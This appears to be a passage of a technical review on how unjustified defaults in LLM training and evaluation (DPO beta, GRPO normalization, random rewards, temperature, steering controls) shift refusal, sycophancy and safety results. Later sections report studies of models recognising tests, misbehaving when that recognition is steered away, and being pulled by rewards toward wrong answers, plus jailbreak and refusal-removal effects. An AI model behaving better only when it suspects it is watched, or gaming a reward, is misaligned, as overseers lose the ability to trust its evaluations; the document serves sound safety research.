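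Researchers who search for the best $\beta$ usually don't end up at 0.1. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried six values between 0.001 and 0.1 in four setups with Llama and Mistral models, and the best were 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.003. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, also describes a search over $\beta$, learning rate and batch size. The 2025 paper measured answer quality with an automated judge, so its values are as arbitrary as 0.1 for refusal or sycophancy.

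### One number, two effects

Published descriptions conflict on whether a larger $\beta$ makes updates stronger or weaker. The derivation implies that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the opposite, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the model closer to the reference.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows how both can be right. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so the slope is $-\beta/2$, and halving $\beta$ halves the first update. The coefficient thus sets both where training is heading and how fast it gets there. If training effectively stops once the slope is smaller than some threshold $\tau$, it stops at

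$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

This is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\,\tau$. Below $2\tau$ the model never leaves its starting point.

Kruzhilov's experiments on Qwen3-4B showed this pattern. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and the model barely moved from the reference at the smallest values of $\beta$. These runs used plain gradient descent, whereas optimizers such as Adam rescale their updates and partly hide the effect, though it reappears when $\beta$ is small enough. A published $\beta$ is therefore incomplete without the optimizer and learning rate. Two runs can also have nearly identical loss curves even though one has moved several times as far from the reference.

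At more typical values, loosening the penalty can do obvious damage. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models on the preferences of people with different values. With $\beta=0.05$, one version of the 70-billion-parameter model started counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself at the end of its answers, so the researchers raised $\beta$ to 0.2 for that version only. Other damage is harder to notice. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) varied $\beta$ around 0.1 on Mistral-7B and found that at lower values, the model gave confident false answers more often and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. At 0.05, it gave confident false answers to 7.6% of 22,267 questions.

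A stricter penalty isn't always better. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the middle of the three penalty values tested, 0.03, gave the best results on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

### Refusal, length and sycophancy

There is little direct evidence on how the KL penalty affects refusal. In *WRDO* (2026), a study of training that weakens refusal, a larger penalty preserved more of it. For ordinary safety training, *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* reports results only at $\beta = 0.1$. The share of safe answers to WildChat prompts rose from 86.0% to 94.2%, but the score for not refusing harmless prompts fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. A higher $\beta$ might have reduced both changes, but results at one value can't show by how much. *SP^2DPO* objects to using one $\beta$ for a whole dataset because this treats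 a serious safety violation and a small difference in style as equally informative.

The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can reach a given $\Delta$ through smaller changes to each token. $\Delta$ can therefore reflect length as well as preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers accumulate disproportionately more KL divergence. An explicit length penalty makes answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward.

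*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes building a company assistant. DPO raised Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian benchmark. Later reinforcement learning combined a length penalty with a higher KL coefficient because the reward model scored long answers higher. The combination controlled length, but the result doesn't show what the KL coefficient did alone.

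For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, theory predicts that the effect of $\beta$ depends on the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same optimum, although they write $\beta$ for its inverse. In the notation used here, if the reference model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$, then for weak optimization the change in that probability is approximately

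$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the average rewards of answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. The sign depends only on the rewards, and $\beta$ determines the size.

Even a slight bias in the judgments can matter. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time and people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. The exact formula for two answers then gives an agreement rate of 27% at $\beta=0.5$ and 65% at $\beta=0.1$.

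To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied more optimization pressure by sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. They did not vary $\beta$, but the theory implies that lowering it would also increase sycophancy on the first group of prompts and reduce it on the second, so an average over all prompts could hide most of the change.

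In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Two test items, one about a flat earth and one about bad arithmetic, measured resistance to false claims, with positive scores for resisting. Mistral-7B scored −1.8 at $\beta=0.001$, +1.6 at 0.002, −0.7 at 0.006 and +1.3 at 0.008. Much of this variation may be chance, since five seeds at $\beta=0.006$ had a standard deviation of about 0.9. At $\beta=0.01$ the main run scored +1.25, but five runs with the same $\beta$ and number of steps, made for another experiment, averaged −0.75. Llama-2-7B's variance at $\beta=0.006$ was over 2,000 times smaller than Mistral-7B's. The study is good evidence that a single run can mislead, but two test items are too few to establish how $\beta$ affects sycophancy.

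### Dividing by length and by spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that became popular for training models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

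Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Every token in answer $i$ receives the weight $A_i/|o_i|$, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that both divisions favor certain answers. The table applies the formula to groups of eight:

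| Answer | Advantage | Advantage without dividing by the spread | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 of 8 correct | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.026 | +0.007 |
| Wrong, 1 of 8 correct | −0.38 | −0.125 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 4 of 8 correct | +1 | +0.5 | +0.010 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 4 of 8 correct | −1 | −0.5 | −0.010 | −0.0025 |

Dividing by length makes the per-token update four times as strong for a 100-token answer as for a 400-token answer. This favors short answers among correct ones, but it also penalizes long wrong answers less per token, so a model that can't solve a problem learns to write longer answers.

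Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that the formula "shouts loudest" about almost-decided prompts, which is true of individual answers but not of whole questions. With eight answers per question, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is correct and to 8 when four are. Without the division, the sums are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the weight of a question with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of the weight of a question with four.

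*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives the extra weight for a question with success rate $p$ as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. On that scale, an improvement from 90% to 100% counts about 3.2 times as much as one from 50% to 60%. If the reward were for refusing harmful requests, this normalization would give more weight to eliminating rare failures. A safety team might well want that, even if it didn't choose the normalization for that reason.

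Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the spread and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with both versions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth, made wrong answers much shorter, and preserved reasoning performance. The division by length may also partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

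Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so the division creates a bias.

Later measurements suggest the effects can be modest. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), which compared an early and a late stage of GRPO training on only 100 grade-school math problems, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at 212. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalizations one at a time in a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% of problems with two seeds, against 52.6% for a standard run, a difference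 no larger than the one between seeds. However, accuracy after a short run may be a poor test, since the derivation predicts longer wrong answers rather than more of them.

### Rewards assigned at random

A random reward looks like the most neutral default possible. If a coin flip decides whether an answer gets 1 or 0, the advantage is independent of the answer and averages zero, so the average update is zero too:

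$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\big] = 0$$

In a group of eight, the flips all agree less than 1% of the time, so nearly every question updates the model. These updates should cancel out over a long run, like noise that changes at every step.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that the effects of random rewards don't always cancel out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

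Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a rule that GRPO inherited from PPO to keep updates small. The model writes a batch of answers and then takes several training steps on them. For each token, let $\rho$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

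where clip replaces any $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual default is $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing it up, and once it has fallen by 20%, a negative advantage stops pushing it down.

These limits affect common and rare tokens differently, although they look symmetric. A token with a probability of 5% has limits of 4% and 6%. A token at 90% has a lower limit of 72% and an upper limit of 108%, which no probability can reach. The lower limit blocks some downward pushes and the upper limit blocks none, so random pushes tend to raise the token's probability. The same is true of any token above 83%. Training on random rewards would then reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues argued that reinforcing this habit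 improved its mathematics.

One objection is that Qwen's training data probably included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcing existing behaviors could simply help such a model recall answers. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

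Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. They found that clipping instead makes the model's output more predictable, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't explain. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they attribute these gains to the strength of the initial model. Their experiments on several model families are more persuasive than their bound, because the bound grows as the smallest probability of any token shrinks, and in a real vocabulary some tokens have probabilities extremely close to zero.

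Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

The prompt format is one such detail. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard Qwen template and 69.0% with no template. The 18.4-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Some of that gain could therefore come from training undoing the harm of a poorly chosen template, which is another arbitrary default.

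Researchers now broadly accept that random rewards can raise some models' benchmark scores, especially those of Qwen's math models. *Checking the Checkers* also finds agreement that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the quality of the reward, and that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise scores, partly because their studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The studies measured mathematics, so it is unknown whether random rewards also reinforce habits such as refusal or sycophancy.

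### Temperature and other decoding defaults

Some defaults take effect only after training, when the finished model writes its answer. The best known is temperature, $T$. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the model uses its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor likely tokens, and at $T=0$ the model always picks the likeliest one.

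Many safety tests use $T=0$ because it makes results easier to reproduce, but this setting can hide or exaggerate a risk. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses. If the model starts to comply with a harmful request 10% of the time at $T=1$, it does so 4% of the time at $T=0.7$ and never at $T=0$. If it starts to comply 60% of the time at $T=1$, it always does at $T=0$. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely response to each request even more likely, so the average compliance rate over a benchmark can rise or fall.

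Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
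| 0.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The labels should never change at $T=0$. Larsen attributes the changes that did occur to rounding on graphics processors, which can alter a close decision, and to inconsistent labeling. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 came from the labeling alone.

Average compliance did not rise steadily with temperature and was lowest, at 3.0%, at $T=1$. Larsen suggests that higher temperatures may produce less coherent answers that fail to address the request. Another possibility is that the model becomes less likely to answer requests it usually answers. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness rise with temperature in their fine-tuned Llama models, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the prompts.

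Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such prompts, 89% were unstable, meaning that no single label applied to at least 80% of the answers. The models fully complied with the copyright prompts 46% of the time. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore be more sensitive to temperature than one with only flagrant ones.

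Other decoding settings can hide compliance completely. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* samples at $T=0.7$ from at most the 40 likeliest tokens and uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the threshold. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 92%, that token is the whole set, and a model that would otherwise comply 8% of the time refuses every time. A user who turns nucleus sampling off and asks ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one answer.

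## How to test whether a default is neutral

Decoding settings can hide compliance from a safety test, and so can too few prompts, too few draws or a poorly chosen list of behaviors. A sound test of a default has seven steps:

1. List every setting that the method needs and nobody has justified.
2. State which kind of neutrality the test is about, for which behavior, and how large a change would matter.
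3. Choose the side behaviors before running anything.
4. Vary one default over many draws and keep the rest fixed.
5. Estimate the mean effect and the draw effect separately.
6. Replace the default with a deliberately meaningful value, to see how much the setting could change.
7. Repeat the test on a second model.

### Listing the settings

Tables of training settings usually mix the researchers' own choices with values that the software supplied. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes the two. Its fine-tuning table labels the dropout rate of 0 and one model's limit on gradient size as framework defaults that the researchers did not set. The paper also reports that they halved the other model's learning rate after training diverged.

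The list is more useful if it translates the numbers into behavior. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, train an attacker model and a defender model against each other. They keep an archive of attacks that once worked, so that the defender can train on them again. For each attack, the archive holds a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$. Each round starts by multiplying both counts by 0.90, and the estimated threat is

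$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The method deletes an attack once $\hat p$ is below 0.45 and $s+f$ is above 2. A new attack starts with one success. If the defender refuses it in each of the next two rounds, $s$ becomes 0.81, $f$ becomes 1.9, and $\hat p$ falls to 0.38, so the method deletes it. With a cutoff of 0.35, deletion would take three refusals in a row. Yu and colleagues include sensitivity analyses.

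### Stating the claim

The claim that a default is neutral can't be tested without specifying a behavior and a size of change. To test for inertness, one could check whether unlearning, averaged over target vectors, changes harmful compliance by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. To test for interchangeability, one could check whether the standard deviation of harmful compliance between vectors is below 2 points. Anyone can check symmetry without an experiment by reading the sampling rule.

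The margin matters because a small, noisy test will usually find no significant difference, even when the default has an effect. A test supports neutrality only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the margin is 2 points, an estimate of 0 with an interval from −5 to +5 doesn't support neutrality, but an estimate of +1 with an interval from +0.5 to +1.5 does, even though the effect is real.

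### Choosing side behaviors in advance

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should leave unchanged: general abilities, behavior closely related to the target, and that related behavior under unusual prompts such as jailbreaks. They steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests, using five methods each meant to preserve refusal of harmful ones. With one method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU accuracy fell by 1 point, safety on plain harmful requests by 3 points, and safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak attached by 25 points.

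Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points, while safety on plain requests changed by −10 to +5 points. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, two measured closely related behavior, and none measured it under attack.

Siu and colleagues' benchmark covers 18 datasets and provides a ready-made list of behaviors to test. Steering changed reasoning by less than 2% on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed moral and political judgments by more than 10%, and did the same to social behaviors such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation. Researchers who check only general ability are therefore testing where side effects are least likely to appear.

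Siu and colleagues summarize the unintended changes in one number:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(y_j' - y_j\big)^2}$$

where $y_j$ and $y_j'$ are the scores on dataset $j$ before and after steering. Squaring keeps a gain on one dataset from canceling a loss on another. It also turns measurement noise into apparent change, so even an unmodified model gets a value above zero if its answers vary between runs. Running the unmodified model twice and computing $E$ between the two runs gives a baseline.

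### How many draws and how many prompts

If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Korznikov and colleagues found an average rate of 4.6% for random steering on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes $n$ about 64. By the same formula, if 100 trials produce no failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

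A trial here is one vector paired with one request, and the pairs have to be independent. Testing 64 requests with one vector isn't enough, because an unusually safe vector would pass most of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes that share a vector, $m$ requests with that vector are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With $\rho=0.05$, 100 requests count as about 17.

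The number of draws limits what a researcher can learn about the draw effect, no matter how many prompts each draw gets. The table's middle column assumes that the effects roughly follow a normal distribution, but the last column does not.

| Draws | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Share of draws that could be harmful although the test found none |
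|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 14% |
| 60 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 5% |

Machine learning papers often use three seeds, which give almost no information about the spread. Ten draws will usually reveal a common problem, but finding a rare one takes dozens.

Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces measurement noise. In a 2024 study of steering with interpretable features, Anthropic generated 10 answers per question, and its plots still fluctuated near a steering factor of zero. Such noise is tolerable in a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of questions, but not in conclusions about single questions.

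### Separating the mean effect from the draw effect

Suppose $K$ draws give scores with standard deviation $s$, and the measurement noise in each score has standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The standard deviation of the draw effect, $\sigma_\delta$, and the standard error of the mean are

$$\sigma_\delta = \sqrt{s^2-\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt K}$$

For example, 10 vectors might give an average harmful compliance of 8% with a standard deviation of 3 points, measured on 400 requests each. Measurement noise is then about $\sqrt{0.08\times0.92/400}$, or 1.4 points, which leaves a draw effect of 2.7 points. The standard error of the mean is 0.95 points, so the 95% interval is ±2.1 points. Ten draws therefore couldn't show that the change is within 2 points, even if the estimated change were zero. Sixteen draws would narrow the interval to ±1.6 points.

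The same rule applies to base models. If results from one base model have a standard error of 3.44 points, averaging over three separately pretrained ones reduces it to $3.44/\sqrt3$, or 1.99.

The score of the unmodified model enters every difference, so an error in it shifts all the differences equally, and taking more draws doesn't reduce it. That score is worth measuring several times more precisely than the others.

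The draws also have to differ in only one respect. In unlearning, changing the seed often changes both the target vector and the data order, which is one reason the uneven random controls on Mistral-7B are hard to interpret. Changing the vector with the data order fixed, and then the data order with the vector fixed, separates their effects.

### Testing many behaviors at once

With 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{18}$, or 60%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.28%. Holm's method, which is never less powerful than Bonferroni's, compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/18$, the next with $0.05/17$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

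Corrections for multiple comparisons are appropriate for claiming that a default changed some behavior. They also make harm easier to miss, so a safety team might take changes flagged without correction and check them on new draws. The claim that a default is neutral for all 18 behaviors needs no correction, because every behavior's interval must fall inside its margin, which becomes harder to achieve as behaviors are added.

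The number of random controls also limits how small a p-value can be. If a researcher ranks one vector against $K$ random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, or about 9% with ten controls. Reaching 5% takes 19 controls, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 18 behaviors takes 359. A method that needs fewer controls is to standardize the changes, take the largest one across all behaviors for each vector, and rank those maxima. This ranking accounts for the number of behaviors, so 19 controls are enough to reach 5%.

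### What a control should keep the same

A steering vector or target could affect a model through its length, the directions it favors, the procedure that produced it or its meaning. A control should share all of these properties except the one under test.

The usual control is an isotropic vector of the same length, which tests whether length alone explains an effect. But vectors of equal length can differ in how strongly they affect behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly individual sparse autoencoder features had to be steered to produce a fixed behavioral effect, and found that the required strength varied between features. The positions of nearby features in the autoencoder's dictionary partly predicted this strength, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, position predicted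 only whether a feature would respond at all.

Isotropic vectors also point mostly in directions where real activations hardly vary. To match the covariance of real activations, take the activations $x_a$ and $x_b$ of two randomly chosen texts and use

$$v = x_a - x_b, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v]=0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v)=2\Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Scaling $v$ to the required length then gives a random vector that favors the same directions as the model's own activity.

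Shuffling the labels tests the procedure used to compute a steering vector. If the vector is the difference between average activations on two groups of prompts, randomly reassigning the prompts to the groups and repeating the calculation gives a vector produced in the same way but with no intended meaning. If the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts and there is no real difference between them, the shuffled vector has covariance $\Sigma(1/n_1+1/n_2)$, which is proportional to the covariance of the real activations, $\Sigma$. The shuffled vector is usually much shorter than the original, so it needs to be rescaled to the same length.

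Random interpretable features are the same kind of direction that developers use. Comparing a chosen feature with them shows whether it has a larger effect than features in general. They aren't a neutral baseline, because harmless-looking features weakened refusal about as much as random vectors did.

Methods that remove a component can set it to zero or to its average. Zero can be an unusual value if the component is normally far from zero. One steering method in the benchmark by Siu and colleagues instead moves the component to its average on prompts without the target behavior. If zero and the average give different results, some of the effect comes from the replacement value.

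### When random directions match the standard method

The vision-language study by Lee and colleagues shows why the details of a control matter. They trained models to refuse requests that are harmful only in combination with an image, such as a question about the warmest place to put one's hands next to a picture of a fire. They then tried to undo this training by deleting directions from the activations in layers 14 to 27. The table gives the change in the percentage of safe answers for random directions and for the difference of means, the standard way to find a refusal direction:

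| Model and safety training | Random directions | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on examples | −10.5 | −11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reinforcement learning | −9.8 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples | −11.6 | −13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, reinforcement learning | −10.1 | −1.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the −11.7 isn't evidence that the standard method found what controls refusal. The table supports this conclusion, because random directions had a much larger effect than the standard direction in the two models trained with reinforcement learning.

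The comparison is uneven because the random control deleted four directions and the standard method deleted one. But the number of directions can't fully explain the result. Another method also deleted four, chosen because they distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones, and it lowered safety by only 2.5 points on the fine-tuned Qwen model. Four random directions hold about 0.1% of an activation's squared length in a model with 3,584 dimensions, so a 10-point drop from deleting them is surprisingly large. Testing new random directions and repeating the run with no deletion would help explain it.

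The test used 80 items, so each answer is worth 1.25 points and the gap between −10.5 and −11.7 is about one answer. The margins reported beside these scores, such as ±0.13 points, therefore can't include the uncertainty from having only 80 items. The safety scores also count only coherent answers, which matters most for a control made from the fifth to eighth strongest directions of variation in the activations. Deleting those directions lowered safety by 41 points, but only 54% of the answers were still coherent. Matching the variance of real activations can therefore produce a control that damages the model more than the method under test does.

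### Random features in a system card

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a random control on a commercial model. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it recognized tests. They gave it 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave. The unsteered model never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test.

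Steering against directions related to recognizing tests reduced mentions of being tested for every direction tried, and raised misbehavior to at most 8–9%. Steering with ten random features of the same length also reduced these mentions, though by less, and caused no misbehavior. Some of the reduction therefore came from steering in general.

Anthropic took the absence of misbehavior as evidence that a strong disturbance alone doesn't cause it. This is good evidence about the typical feature, but as the table of draws shows, finding no effect in ten draws is compatible with 26% of features having an effect.

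In a further experiment with 50 longer scenarios, the strongest effects of the chosen directions clearly exceeded the spread of effects from random features. This compares the best of several chosen directions with ordinary random ones. Even if $k$ chosen directions were no different from 10 random ones, a chosen direction would have the largest effect with probability $k/(k+10)$, or half the time for $k=10$. The size of the gap is therefore better evidence of a difference than the ranking is.

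### Using a meaningful value on purpose

If a random target changes nothing, the setting may have no influence, or the test may be too weak to detect it. Replacing the random target with a meaningful vector can distinguish the two. In unlearning, a refusal target made Llama-3-8B decline every harmless request. This shows that the setup can affect refusal, which makes the small change with a random target informative.

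The meaningful value should have the same length and go through the same training as the random one, and its opposite is worth testing too. If neither affects the behavior, the researcher should suspect the benchmark before declaring the default neutral. Lee and colleagues had a comparable check, which showed that refusal in Qwen was quite sensitive to some directions. They computed a direction from how the model's preference for refusing responds to changes in its activations, and steering along it lowered the rate of safe answers to 18.7%, compared with 67.8% for the random control.

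A large effect from a meaningful value shows what the setting could do and which behaviors should be tested with the largest number of random values. It doesn't show that random values also have large effects.

### Reading a vector directly

Tests of behavior can miss an effect that nobody thought to measure, so it would help to examine directly what a vector encodes. The simplest way is to compute its cosine with known concept vectors and compare the results with $1/\sqrt d$, the typical magnitude for a random direction in $d$ dimensions. This method can find only the concepts the researcher chose to check.

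Another way to test a vector is to multiply it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. Random vectors also give some tokens high scores. If a random vector's scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 128,000 will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. A list of tokens that seems to have a theme therefore means little unless its scores exceed those of random vectors. The method is also less reliable for vectors from early layers, because later layers transform them before the output.

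One newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an activation oracle to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript of a blackmail scenario. Anthropic counted a transcript as a case of unspoken awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about being in an evaluation.

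This rule multiplies false alarms. If the oracle wrongly mentions an evaluation for 1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, the rule flags 39% of transcripts with no evaluation awareness. At a 2% error rate, it flags 64%. Anthropic found that steering lowered the rate of unspoken awareness but left it fairly high. Some of the remainder could be false alarms, and measuring the oracle's error rate on unrelated transcripts would show how much.

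The same oracle can also give accurate descriptions. In one training problem, the correct answer was 24 but the reward favored 48. The oracle described an activation from the problem statement as a standard problem with the answer 48, and a separate method supported this by tracing the model's answer to a feature for "say 48".

It is unclear whether such oracles find real meanings in random vectors. They produce text for any input, and a large random vector is unlike the activations they normally describe, so their answers could be meaningless or repeat common themes from their training. In a fair test, someone would grade the oracle's descriptions of random, covariance-matched and real concept vectors, all of equal length, without knowing which is which. Even a correct description wouldn't predict every effect of a vector, as the harmful "brand identity" feature shows.

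Agreement between tools supports an interpretation only if the tools would disagree when it is wrong. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't report its two main sets of tools together on the episodes most relevant to alignment. The published results fit both the hypothesis that the vectors track something like emotions and the hypothesis that they track the kind of situation the model is in, and Peiris proposes a test to distinguish the two.

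### Repeating the test on a second model

Results from one model often fail to carry over to others. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering against test recognition raised misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on misbehavior in Claude Opus 4.5. Results can also differ between versions of one model, as an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to this steering than the final one.

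The second model should differ from the first in a way that could change the default's effect. For RMU, a model with LayerNorm would be a good choice, because LayerNorm removes the part that all RMU's targets share. To learn whether an effect depends on the pretraining run, a researcher needs models that have the same design and data but come from different runs, such as those in DataDecide.

Getting the same result in two models is still weak evidence about all models. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested having a model rewrite sensitive questions before answering them, to make its answers more helpful. This helped in six of seven models. In the seventh, Mistral-7B, the new answers lost to the original ones in 55% of comparisons and won in 23%. Someone who had tested any two of the other six would have expected the method to work there too.

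### Running every reasonable combination

Varying one default at a time can miss interactions between them. A random target might be harmless at a coefficient of 6.5 and harmful at 20. Psychologists deal with a similar problem using multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results.

Steering research already tries many of the settings this test would compare. Siu and colleagues search every second layer between 25% and 80% of a model's depth, with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. For a model with 32 layers, that gives 54 combinations of layer and nonzero coefficient. Measuring side behavior for all the combinations that produce the target behavior about equally well would show whether the selected combination's side behavior is typical.

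In one comparison, side effects often more than doubled without the copied KL cutoff of 0.1. Applying steering only to prompts that resembled the target reduced them again in most cases, with little or no loss of effectiveness.

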